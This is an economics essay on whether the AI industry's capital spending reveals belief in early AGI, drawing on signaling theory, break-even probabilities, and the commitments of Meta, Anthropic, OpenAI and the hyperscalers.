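A signal can also be honest because some signalers benefit more from it than others. Suppose every chick uses 2 units of energy to beg, and the food it gets is worth 5 units to a hungry chick and 1 to a well-fed one. Only the hungry chick gains by begging. AI investment is closer to this case than to the peacock's tail, because believers and doubters differ mainly in the returns they expect.

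Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, supply a general proof. Their model has a signaler of quality q that asks for an amount z of some resource, and a receiver that would like to give a signaler of that quality exactly ẑ. In the version where costs and benefits simply add up, the signaler's payoff close to the honest request is

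B(ẑ) + D(q) − ε(z − ẑ)².

B(ẑ) is the benefit of receiving the honest amount, and D(q) is whatever an honest signaler loses or gains by signaling. The last term is the penalty for asking for too much or too little. Honesty is stable as long as ε is positive. If ε is 1 and the honest request is 3, asking for 5 lowers the signaler's payoff by 4, whatever the value of D(q). An honest signal can therefore lower the signaler's payoff, leave it unchanged or raise it. Számadó and colleagues cite evidence that peacocks with longer trains take off faster, so the train may not be much of a handicap.

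Penn and Számadó criticize biologists for measuring the absolute costs of signals but rarely testing the differences that Grafen's model depends on. People who add up AI budgets to infer what companies believe make the same mistake.

### Estimating the value if AGI comes late

Most of V_N comes from ordinary customers, resale, use in the company's existing products, and the option to stop building partway. Mark Zuckerberg mentioned versions of all four in Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). He said Meta would build capacity early in case superintelligence, a more demanding goal than AGI, arrived within a few years. If it took longer, he said, Meta would use the extra computing in its core business or could sell it to outsiders. In the worst case, Meta would temporarily slow construction and grow into what it had already built.

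**Ordinary customers.** An observer can estimate demand from signed contracts, how full existing data centers are, and current prices for computing. In a 2026 letter to shareholders, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy wrote that the company was not investing about $200 billion that year "on a hunch" and cited customer commitments, including more than $100 billion from OpenAI. An AI developer's commitment is less reassuring than a bank's, because the developer may be able to pay only if AI advances quickly. Suppose $40 million of a $90 million V_N comes from an AI developer that would pay in only half of the cases where AGI comes late, and that the capacity would otherwise stand idle. V_N then falls to $70 million, and p\* rises from 4.8% to 13%.

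Current prices are a starting point for estimating resale value. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg said that the company was receiving many offers for its computing at well above what it had paid. But V_N depends on prices if AGI comes late, when companies that had counted on early AGI might all sell at once and push prices down.

The lifespan of the equipment gives a rough check. Amazon expects data centers to last at least 30 years, but chips, servers and networking equipment only five or six. Suppose $40 million of the $100 million pays for buildings that last 30 years and $60 million pays for chips that last six, and both lose value evenly. After four years they would be worth about $55 million, or $37 million in present value at a discount rate of 10%. To break even, the data center would have to earn the other $63 million, also in present value,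 during those four years, after running costs.

**Existing products.** This value is the extra profit that more computing would bring to the company's existing businesses. Zuckerberg described Meta's apps and advertising as "compute-starved" in the 2025 call. Meta's advertising revenue was $59.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so a lasting 1% increase would bring in about $2.4 billion a year. Five years of that added revenue has a present value of about $9 billion, before subtracting any extra costs.

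An increase of that size is plausible. In the 2025 call, chief financial officer Susan Li said a new advertising model that used more computing had raised conversions on Instagram by more than 2% in tests. Conversions are the purchases and other actions that advertisers want. Revenue may not rise by the same percentage, and the gains would shrink once Meta had used up the best opportunities.

Zuckerberg conceded that building a couple of years too early would mean "some loss and depreciation". With the same mix of buildings and chips as before, two idle years would use up about $23 million of every $100 million. If the company recovered the rest, p\* would be about 10%. If only a quarter of the outcomes in which AGI comes late were this bad and the company broke even in the others, p\* would be about 3%. Zuckerberg had reason to make these alternatives sound good, because he was speaking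 to investors who wanted to know how the spending would affect profits. The offers from outside buyers and the advertising tests are better evidence, although the company reported those too.

A company can keep the option to stop by preparing a site now and deciding later whether to fill it with chips. Li said in 2025 that Meta was staging its data center sites this way, and in 2026 that for 2028 and beyond it was laying "data center and network foundations" and leaving decisions about servers until later.

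Suppose a $100 million site requires $30 million now for land, power and a building, and $70 million later for specialized chips. By the time the second payment is due, the company will know whether AGI is coming early. If it isn't, the company keeps the $70 million and sells the unfinished site for $15 million, so V_N is $85 million and p\* is 7%. If the company instead had to pay the full $100 million at the start, and the finished site was worth only $20 million when AGI came late, p\* would be 29%.

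In practice, the company won't know for certain whether AGI will come late. If false alarms led it to finish the site in a quarter of the cases where AGI came late, its average loss across all the late cases would rise from $15 million to about $31 million, and p\* would be 14%.

The order for chips can reveal more than the original announcement. When the second payment is due, a company that is still unsure has to choose between selling the unfinished site for $15 million and paying $70 million to complete it. Completing it is worthwhile only if

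p × 300 + (1 − p) × 20 − 70 ≥ 15,

which means that p must be at least 23%. A company that announces a staged project may think early AGI unlikely and simply want to keep the option open.

### Four ways to spend the same $100 million

The table below compares a general data center, a staged site, a specialized training site and a research program with no saleable output. The figures are illustrative and in millions of dollars. Each investment would be worth $300 million if AGI came early, so only V_N differs.

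| Investment | V_N | Loss if AGI comes late | p\* | AGI believer's expected gain | Product optimist's expected gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General data center | 90 | 10 | 4.8% | +95 | +0.5 |
| Staged site with exit rights | 85 | 15 | 7% | +92.5 | −4.25 |
| Specialized training site | 20 | 80 | 29% | +60 | −66 |
| Research program with no saleable output | 0 | 100 | 33% | +50 | −85 |

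The AGI believer would make all four investments, and the product optimist would make only the first. A company that gave early AGI a 10% chance would also choose the staged site, but would turn down the training site and the research program. Those two investments are therefore much stronger evidence that a company expects AGI early.

The table gives the training site a low V_N on the assumption that it has few other uses and soon becomes outdated. Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* reports that some industry experts expect nobody to train a leading model in the same data center twice, because the chips will be outdated and the largest clusters will have grown. The essay also raises the question of what big technology companies will do with their smaller clusters once everyone has larger ones. If they use those clusters to run AI products for ordinary customers, a site built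 for training has a higher V_N than the table gives it.

The research program produces nothing to sell, but the company may be able to cancel it. Suppose it costs $25 million a year for four years, and the company can stop after the first year if early AGI looks unlikely. The loss is then $25 million, and p\* is 11%. An observer should count only the money that the company can no longer avoid spending. A prize of $2 billion would also lower p\* to 5%, even with the full $100 million at risk.

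### When a small percentage is still a vast sum

Even a 10% loss can be an enormous amount of money. EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026) puts Meta's forecast for its 2026 capital expenditure at $135 billion to $145 billion. A 10% loss on $140 billion would be $14 billion, and one could object that no company would risk so much without believing in early AGI.

Whether the risk is worthwhile depends on the potential gain. Multiplying every figure for the general data center by 1,000 gives a cost of $100 billion, a loss of $10 billion if AGI comes late and a gain of $200 billion if it comes early. The break-even probability is still 4.8%.

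The company's wealth matters too, because a loss that could ruin one company may hardly affect another. Suppose a company considers every doubling of its wealth equally valuable, which economists represent with a logarithm. If its wealth is W, it should invest only if its probability of early AGI is at least

ln(W / (W − L)) / ln((W + G) / (W − L)).

For the $100 million data center, with a possible loss of $10 million and a possible gain of $200 million, this gives 5.2% for a company worth $1 billion, 8.8% for one worth $100 million, and 22% for one worth $20 million that borrows the rest of the cost. The same data center is therefore much better evidence of short timelines when a small company builds it. Sequoia Capital suggests that only companies that can withstand big write-offs can now afford to compete in AI infrastructure. If so, a given loss is the weakest evidence of short timelines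 for the companies that spend the most.

For Meta, $14 billion is a little less than its profit of $15.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and just under three weeks of revenue at the rate reported in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). But Meta has less money to spare than it did in 2025. Its cash and marketable securities exceeded its debt by $15.6 billion in September 2025 but by only $6.6 billion in June 2026. Its free cash flow, the money left after capital expenditure, was $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and EconoTimes reports that it was minus $2.12 billion a year later.

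Zuckerberg has also said he would accept a much larger loss to avoid being unprepared for superintelligence, according to Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg says he'd rather risk 'misspending a couple of hundred billion'*. A loss of $200 billion would be more than three years of Meta's profit at its recent rate. Ignoring risk aversion, someone who gave early superintelligence a 50% chance would risk that loss for a gain of $200 billion, while someone who gave it a 5% chance would need a gain of $3.8 trillion. To infer Zuckerberg's probability, an observer would have to know how much he thinks superintelligence would be worth to Meta.

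Zuckerberg's own explanation doesn't require a high probability of early superintelligence. The Decoder quotes him as saying that Meta should "bet and act as if" superintelligence will be ready in two to three years, because "there's a shot at that".

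## Checking what is binding and who would bear the loss

The loss in the break-even formula is what the company making the decision would lose if AGI came late. Headlines about AI spending usually give a much larger figure, which may include money the company has not yet promised, payments it can still cancel, and losses that would fall on its suppliers or lenders.

Suppose an AI developer announces that it will spend $100 billion on computing over ten years. The table shows how that figure might shrink.

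| Step | Amount left ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Spending the developer has announced | 100 |
| Contracts it has signed | 70 |
| Payments it owes even if it uses nothing | 50 |
| Present value of those payments, spread evenly over ten years, at 10% | 31 |
| Loss after using or reselling capacity worth 60% of that | 12 |

If the developer would gain a net $25 billion from early AGI and lose $12 billion without it, the break-even probability is about one-third. An observer who treated the whole $100 billion as the loss would calculate 80% and greatly overestimate how confident the developer must be.

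### Four kinds of cost

Political scientists have a similar problem with threats of war, since a leader who would never fight still gains from seeming willing to. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways to make a threat costly. A leader can *sink costs* by spending money at the start, for instance on mobilizing troops, or *tie hands* by making a public threat that voters will punish them for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

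Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, points out that these two kinds of cost differ both in when the sender incurs them and in whether their size depends on what the sender does later. The possible combinations of these two features give four kinds of cost.

| | Sender pays whatever it does later | Cost depends on what the sender does later |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
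| Paid later | Installment cost | Tied-hands cost |

When a country builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost. The government pays for them now but recovers some of that cost if it carries out its threat to fight, because the shelters make war less damaging.

Unlike a sunk cost, an installment cost may never be paid, because the sender can change its mind. Quek notes that the sender may therefore need to tie its hands as well. A company that plans to spend $10 billion a year on computing could also change its mind. It would tie its hands by signing a contract that makes it pay even if it stops using the computing.

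In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply the four kinds to rivalry between states over AI, asking how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Sunk and installment costs work poorly here because an aggressive state would gain even more than a restrained one from calming its rivals, and so would accept the same costs. Patell and Guest think reducible costs are more promising, such as assets that the United States would get back only if it kept its promise. They also warn that sums that are large today might seem trivial after massive economic growth from AI. The same would be true of a long computing contract. A $10 billion bill in 2035 might be trivial for a company that had built AGI but crushing for one that had not.

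### What observers find credible

Quek also ran four experiments, one for each kind of cost, to test how people react to it. The participants were 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017, and each took part in one experiment. They all read that Country X was threatening to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. They then read that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10, on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly", and rated how likely X was to carry it out, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The table gives the average ratings.

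| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A cost of 10 made the threat clearly more credible than a cost of 0 in every experiment except the one on installment costs, where the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.147). A cost of 2 helped only when the cost was reducible. For the other three kinds, the threat was on average slightly less credible at 2 than at 0, though this could also be due to chance. Quek relates this to Fearon's conjecture that a small signal may suggest the sender isn't determined enough to send a bigger one.

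The experiments measured what people find credible, which may differ from what is informative. Country X was imaginary, so nobody's rating could be right or wrong. The description of a threat also affected its rating. At a cost of 0, average ratings for the four threats ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, a gap of 1.34 points. That is almost three times the effect of raising a tied-hands cost from 0 to 10.

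People can also overlook an informative signal. In an earlier experiment from 2016, Quek found that players with more resolve were more likely to pay a sunk cost, so the payment was evidence of resolve. But their opponents were just as likely to give in without the payment as with it. If investors or journalists find an AI budget convincing, that is therefore poor evidence that the budget reflects a belief in early AGI.

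### Classifying AI commitments

Most AI commitments resemble one of Quek's four kinds, and some combine several.

| Commitment | Closest kind of cost | What the company could lose if AGI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Chips it has already bought | Sunk | The price, minus what it earns from using or reselling them |
| Land and power for a later data center | Reducible | The price, minus the resale value, if it never builds |
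| Take-or-pay contract | Installment | The minimum payments, minus what the capacity earns |
| Contract with an exit fee or notice period | Tied hands | The fee, or the payments during the notice period |
| Letter of intent | Weak tied hands | Some reputation and the cost of negotiating |
| Public spending target | Weak tied hands | Some reputation |

Under a take-or-pay contract, a customer pays for an agreed amount of capacity whether or not it uses it. The customer commits to these payments when it signs, so a payment made three years later is not evidence of what it expects from AGI by then.

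A letter of intent describes a deal that the parties hope to make. In 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia signed one to invest $100 billion in OpenAI. According to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026), the planned investment became a $30 billion equity stake in early 2026. Anyone who counted the letter as an investment would have overstated Nvidia's stake by $70 billion.

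Quek's categories don't fit AI investment perfectly because they describe a sender who controls whether it recovers a reducible cost. A government that has built bomb shelters, for example, can choose to fight. A company that owns a data center can't choose to have AGI arrive. Whether it recovers its money depends on its own later decisions and on outside events, such as a technical breakthrough or strong demand from ordinary customers. The categories help show which payments a company can still avoid, but an observer also has to estimate what the data center's capacity would earn in each case.

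Chips are also not a pure sunk cost in Fearon's sense. A pure sunk cost doesn't change how attractive the sender's later choices are, but owning chips makes it cheaper for a company to continue its AI plans than to start from nothing. If the company continues after its leaders lose confidence in early AGI, the earlier purchase may be the reason.

### Anthropic's $900 billion

Anthropic had to disclose its commitments in detail when it applied to sell shares to the public. Its November 2 amendment put the total at $895.4 billion, "substantially all" of it for computing and infrastructure (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). Another amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

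| Period | Purchase and lease obligations ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| 12 months after September 30, 2026 | 70.7 |
| Up to the end of 2030, including those 12 months | 451.6 |
| 2031 to 2045 | about 449 |
| Total | 900.9 |

About half the total therefore falls due after 2030, when the four-year window for early AGI will have closed.

The most binding part is what Anthropic owes three cloud companies. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, lists minimum payments of $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by June 2033. Together these come to $276.2 billion, or 31% of the total. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. It can leave any of the three contracts if the supplier fails to fix a serious breach, and it can cancel any block of capacity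 that Microsoft has not delivered. The payments are also worth less today because they are due over several years. Amazon's minimum, for example, has a present value of about $68 billion if Anthropic pays it evenly over ten years and the discount rate is 10%.

Other parts of the total are less firm. An estimated $451.2 billion is payments on leases that Anthropic had signed but that had not begun by September 30, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a count of AI computing contracts. Anthropic can terminate some of these leases, and others depend on conditions such as the landlord getting financing or permits. AIStockWire leaves data center leases out of its main count to avoid counting the same capacity twice. Anthropic's computing contracts in that count total $671.5 billion, of which AIStockWire classifies $441.7 billion as non-cancelable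 and $218 billion as partly cancelable.

A cancellation clause can greatly reduce the amount a company is bound to spend. The investment site inter.capital describes a contract under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for access to its computing clusters, worth up to $45 billion. As of May 2026, either side could use a 90-day exit clause. If that means 90 days' notice, Anthropic was bound to pay only about $3.75 billion at any one time, or 8% of the contract's full value.

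Anthropic could pay the first year's bills of $70.7 billion without AGI. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, which alone would cover them. Its revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $68 billion a year at that pace.

Anthropic's obligations through 2030 are harder to cover. If revenue stayed at the third-quarter level, the company would take in about $288 billion by the end of 2030. With its savings, it would have $420 billion, about $32 billion less than it owes, even if it had no other expenses. At the price range in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its share offering would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. That would cover the shortfall but leave little for salaries and other expenses.

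Anthropic therefore needs to grow, though not necessarily through AGI. After the first year, its existing obligations average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. In the third quarter it spent 58 cents of every dollar of revenue on computing and infrastructure. At that ratio, it would need revenue of about $200 billion a year to meet these obligations, or three times its current annual rate. Its revenue had grown twelvefold over the previous year. A product optimist who gives early AGI only a 5% chance could still expect revenue to triple through coding assistants and other business software, and would sign these contracts.

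A company may also sign a long contract to save money. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly on two items, one of them $5.0 billion of computing on short-term contracts. It told investors that this "currently costs significantly more" than similar computing on contracts lasting several years. Suppose a company can rent equipment for $40 million a year on short contracts, or for $100 million in total if it commits to four years. If it is sure it will need the equipment for three years, the long contract saves it $20 million, whatever it thinks about AGI.

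**Customers who can leave.** These contracts are risky because Anthropic has committed to spend far more than its customers have committed to pay it. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by usage. Many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in remaining performance obligations (services that customers have contracted for but Anthropic has not yet delivered), which is about 1% of what it has committed to spend.

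Anthropic is trying to narrow the gap by offering lower prices to businesses that sign non-cancelable multiyear contracts. But it told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Amodei has said the company plans around a low-growth scenario to make sure it can pay.

We can use these figures to roughly estimate the break-even probability. If Anthropic's payments fall evenly within each period, the full $900.9 billion has a present value of about $530 billion at a 10% discount rate. Suppose the contracts would bring Anthropic a net gain of $1 trillion if AGI came early. If AGI came late and Anthropic recovered 80% of the present value from ordinary customers and resale, it would lose $106 billion, and p\* would be about 10%. If it recovered only half, it would lose $265 billion, and p\* would be about 21%. In both cases, the company could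 think AGI would probably come late and still sign.

### OpenAI's changing totals

OpenAI's commitments are harder to check because it has no public filing of its own. Outsiders rely on company announcements, suppliers' filings and leaked plans.

In 2025 OpenAI's announced commitments reached $1.4 trillion, more than 100 times its revenue of $13.1 billion that year. In February 2026 it told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, which Futurism called "a massive downshift". Five months later the projection had risen to $750 billion, according to Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. OpenAI's own presentation for a computing deal that July put the total for 2026 to 2030 at about $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

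These totals probably changed because they measured different things, not because OpenAI lost more than half its confidence in AGI over the winter and recovered much of it by summer. Stan warns that the February figure covered computing, while the July presentation also included infrastructure. The February figure also stopped at 2030, and some of OpenAI's contracts run for longer.

The signed contracts are a more reliable guide. AIStockWire counted $730.4 billion of them in November 2026, about half of the $1.4 trillion that OpenAI had announced a year earlier. The three largest, with Oracle (about $300 billion), Microsoft ($250 billion) and Amazon ($138 billion), add up to $688 billion. AIStockWire found no public information on whether OpenAI can cancel these three. OpenAI can partly cancel the other $42.4 billion, which covers its contracts with CoreWeave and Cerebras.

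Signed contracts can include money that OpenAI may never owe. Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, estimated that the disclosed contracts would lead to $614 billion of spending by 2030 if everything went to plan. 杨 (2026), in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*, reports the estimate and his reasons for thinking the real figure could be lower. Suppliers deliver the computing in stages, and OpenAI pays as each stage starts running, so construction delays and cancellations would postpone or reduce its payments. The CoreWeave contract is worth at most $22.4 billion, and CoreWeave is not guaranteed to receive that much. Moerdler expects yearly spending under the contracts to peak at $184 billion in 2031.

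Moerdler's estimate is $242 billion below the $856 billion in OpenAI's July presentation. Part of the gap may come from undisclosed contracts or the presentation's wider definition, and the rest was spending that OpenAI had planned but not committed to. If that was true of the whole $242 billion, 28% of OpenAI's projected spending would be no better as evidence than a public forecast.

OpenAI also doesn't expect to pay for everything with its investors' money. In its July presentation, it projected that it would spend $278 billion more than it took in from 2026 to 2030. In May it had projected a shortfall of about $305 billion, even though its plans for computing were smaller then. Stan explains that this is possible because partners finance much of the construction. OpenAI also assumed that its revenue would rise from roughly $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. Its willingness to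 sign depended on how likely it thought that growth was, and someone could expect such growth with or without early AGI.

### When the builder has already sold the capacity

A company that sells a data center's capacity before building it passes part of the bet to the customer. Suppose a hyperscaler can build the $100 million site from the base example, which would be worth $300 million if AGI came early and $20 million if it came late. An AI lab signs a take-or-pay contract worth $105 million today for all the computing the site will ever provide. If the lab is sure to pay, the hyperscaler gains $5 million in either case, so even the skeptic would build.

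The lab now bears the risk. It has promised $105 million for capacity that will be worth $300 million or $20 million, so its break-even probability is (105 − 20) / (300 − 20), or about 30%. An observer looking for belief in early AGI should therefore look at the lab's contract. Counting the hyperscaler's construction as separate evidence would count the same bet twice.

The hyperscaler still bears the risk that the lab won't pay. Suppose that, if the lab failed, the hyperscaler would have received only $60 million and could resell the remaining capacity for $10 million. It would lose $30 million. A gain of $5 million justifies this risk only if the chance of failure is no higher than 5/35, or about 14%.

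If the hyperscaler expects the lab to fail in one in ten of the cases where AGI comes late, and never when it comes early, even the skeptic would build. If it expects failure in half of the late cases, it would build only if it gave early AGI at least a 71% chance. A hyperscaler that builds for an AI lab therefore shows that it trusts the lab to pay. This is evidence of short timelines only if the hyperscaler thinks the lab needs AGI to pay.

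How much this matters depends on the supplier. Amazon's cloud business had a backlog of roughly $578 billion in signed orders at the end of September 2026, and Anthropic's minimum payments made up about 19% of it. AIStockWire counts roughly $300 billion for Oracle, all of it from OpenAI. For smaller suppliers, a single contract can be far larger than the rest of the business. In *Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) divided AI labs' largest commitments by the suppliers' yearly revenue and got 9.9 for Oracle, 2,057 for SB Energy and 3,133 for Nscale.

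Investors seem to see the connection. On October 8, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's yearly revenue was running at nearly $50 billion, compared with the $70 billion that had been circulating. The figures differed because people had defined revenue differently. CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day and Oracle's fell 6%, although Cape Fear Advisors cautions that the timing alone doesn't prove the report caused the falls.

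**Suppliers that also invest.** A supplier can sell capacity to an AI lab and then take back part of the risk by investing in the lab. Amazon promised to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic as Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over a decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). If Amazon invests the full amount, that money could fund up to a quarter of the first $100 billion Anthropic pays it. Fortune (2026) put Amazon's existing stake at about $74 billion, based on a company filing from April.

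Amazon would therefore lose as both a supplier and a shareholder if Anthropic failed. It would also gain more than the contract price if AGI made Anthropic extremely valuable. The shares are better evidence of what Amazon expects from Anthropic than the data centers are, but they could also pay off through ordinary AI products.

Much of the remaining risk falls on investors and lenders who don't choose what to build. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes an investment fund with about 18% of its assets in Anthropic. The fund's investors would lose money if Anthropic made a bad decision, but their losses wouldn't be evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. The same applies to people who buy shares in the public offering. Anthropic is selling 97% of those shares, so nearly all the money would go to the company rather than to existing owners.

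Lenders are most exposed when a supplier has borrowed heavily to build. Moerdler sees limited near-term contract risk for the large cloud companies. He is more concerned about specialized suppliers that rely on expensive financing and need customers to keep renting, because these suppliers would struggle if computing stopped being scarce.

### How borrowing changes the owners' bet

Borrowing can make an investment attractive to owners who think AGI will probably come late. Suppose they set up a separate company to buy the $100 million of equipment in the base example. The owners put in $10 million and lenders provide $90 million. Because the company has limited liability, the lenders can claim its equipment but not the owners' other property.

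If AGI comes early, the equipment is worth $300 million. Ignoring interest, the owners repay $90 million and keep $210 million, a gain of $200 million. If AGI comes late, the equipment is worth $20 million, all of which goes to the lenders. The owners lose their $10 million and the lenders lose $70 million. The owners' break-even probability is therefore

p\* = 10 / (10 + 200) ≈ 4.8%,

compared with 29% if they had paid for everything themselves. The product optimist, who gives early AGI a 5% chance, would now invest. The equipment and its possible values are the same as before, but the lenders now bear seven-eighths of the loss.

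Lenders would normally charge interest to cover this risk. Suppose they give early AGI a probability of r and want to break even on average. They get back $20 million if AGI comes late, so they need to receive 20 + 70/r million dollars if it comes early. The table shows how the lenders' belief affects the owners.

| Lenders' probability of early AGI | Repayment if AGI comes early ($ million) | Owners' gain if AGI comes early ($ million) | Owners' p\* |
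|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 200 | 4.8% |
| 75% | 113 | 177 | 5.4% |
| 50% | 160 | 130 | 7.1% |
| 35% | 220 | 70 | 12.5% |
| 29% | 265 | 25 | 29% |

Lenders who are confident of early AGI charge little, so owners with long timelines can afford to invest. Lenders who give early AGI a 29% chance charge so much that owners need to be as confident as they would if they were investing only their own money. If the lenders' probability is below about 26%, even owners who are certain of early AGI would turn down the loan. When a company borrows against equipment that would be nearly worthless without AGI, the loan may therefore be better evidence of the lenders' timelines than of the owners'.

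Lenders may not need to believe in AGI if they have other protection. If a wealthy parent company guarantees the debt, it has to cover the lenders' $70 million loss. Adding its own $10 million brings its potential loss to $80 million, and p\* returns to 29%. An observer should therefore check for guarantees before concluding that a company has moved the risk elsewhere.

Limited liability also protects owners less when the company has a valuable business to lose. Anthropic's obligations are almost seven times its cash and short-term investments. If its revenue collapsed, much of what it owes suppliers and landlords might go unpaid, but its owners would also lose the whole company, including products that already earn billions of dollars. Suppose that if AGI came late, Anthropic would be worth $300 billion without the contracts but would go bankrupt with them. If the contracts would bring its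 owners a gain of $1 trillion when AGI came early, p\* would be 300/1,300, or 23%.

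## Inferring beliefs from the size of the data-center boom

One company's contracts can reflect its lenders, suppliers or mistakes, so people who read AI spending as evidence that companies expect AGI soon often point to the industry's total spending instead. They argue that no ordinary product could earn that much money back.

### What the five companies spend

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) collected capital expenditure figures for all five hyperscalers, mostly from company filings. The table shows these figures in billions of dollars.

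| Year | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Oracle | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 31 | 5 | 155 |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 9 | 150 |
| 2024 | 83 | 53 | 44 | 39 | 7 | 226 |
| 2025 | 132 | 91 | 65 | 72 | 21 | 381 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 200 | 180 | 175 | 135 | 65 | 755 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 285 | 255 | 250 | 195 | 105 | 1,090 |

The 2025 total is lower than the $410 billion that Goldman reported for only four of these companies, partly because Microsoft's 2025 figure covers the fiscal year that ended in June 2025. The 2026 figures are mainly the companies' forecasts from the first half of the year. No company had issued formal guidance for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that year's spending from signed contracts, leases and recent growth.

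The companies have since raised their plans for 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists their guidance at the end of October as about $220 billion for Amazon, $195 billion to $205 billion for Alphabet, $135 billion to $145 billion for Meta and $170 billion for Microsoft. Using the midpoints of the ranges, the total is $730 billion, which is $40 billion more than in the table.

Oracle also exceeded its forecast, spending $55.7 billion in the fiscal year to May 2026 against a planned $50 billion (Stan, *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more*, 2026). It spent another $28.5 billion in the next three months (24/7 Wall St., *Oracle Q1 FY2027*, 2026). If Oracle keeps up that pace for one more quarter, the five companies will spend roughly $820 billion in 2026, more than five times the 2022 total.

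Some of this money has little to do with AI. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for only $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter of 2026. Budgets can also change without any change in belief. Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast by $5 billion between July and October because other companies delivered capacity late.

Even so, the increase is very large. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the five companies' spending was 0.6% of US GDP in 2022 and is forecast to reach 2.4% in 2026. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% in the late 1990s.

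### How productive AI would have to be

Wachter and Wachter use revealed preference to work out what would make this spending sensible. They assume companies keep investing until the last dollar just breaks even. This assumption is cautious because companies that expected a profit on the last dollar too would have to believe AI was even more productive.

To break even, a dollar of AI equipment has to earn 40 cents a year. Of this, 25 cents covers depreciation, since the model assumes that the equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, and 15 cents is the return that investors require. If z is the productivity of the AI sector and K is its stock of equipment, the last dollar earns

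⅓ · (z/K)^(2/3)

a year, so the return depends only on the ratio of z to K. If productivity doubles, the last dollar earns more than 40 cents, and companies keep building until K has doubled as well. The growth in the stock of equipment therefore shows how much more productive the companies think AI has become.

The next step is to estimate the stock before the boom. The five companies spent about the same amount in 2022 and 2023, so Wachter and Wachter assume they were only replacing worn-out equipment. If $155 billion a year replaces a quarter of the stock, the whole stock is $155 billion / 0.25 = $620 billion.

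Now suppose productivity rises by a factor of m, and the companies adjust in the first of the four years from 2024 to 2027. In that year they replace a quarter of the old stock and expand it from 620 to 620m. In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger stock. Total spending over the four years is then

620 × (0.25 + m − 1 + 3 × 0.25m) = 620 × (1.75m − 0.75).

Actual and projected spending for 2024 to 2027 adds up to 226 + 381 + 755 + 1,090 = $2,452 billion. Setting the two equal gives

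m = (2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.69.

The stock of equipment grows to about $1,667 billion. Of the $2,452 billion, $155 billion replaces old equipment in the first year, $1,047 billion pays for the expansion, and $1,250 billion maintains the larger stock for three years.

The result is sensitive to some of these assumptions. The table shows what happens when one of them changes.

| Assumption | Productivity factor |
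|---|---|
| Original calculation | 2.7 |
| 2026 spending of $822 billion instead of $755 billion | 2.75 |
| Equipment loses 15% of its value a year instead of 25% | 2.2 |
| Spending only up to the end of 2026 | 2.0 |
| Stock at the end of 2027, using each year's actual or projected spending | 3.5 |

The 2027 estimate is particularly important because it makes up 44% of the total. Companies can still change their plans for that year, although many have already signed contracts. Alphabet's purchase commitments rose from $332 billion in March 2026 to $924 billion in September. Fitzgerald expects Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft to spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027, close to the $985 billion in Wachter and Wachter's estimate.

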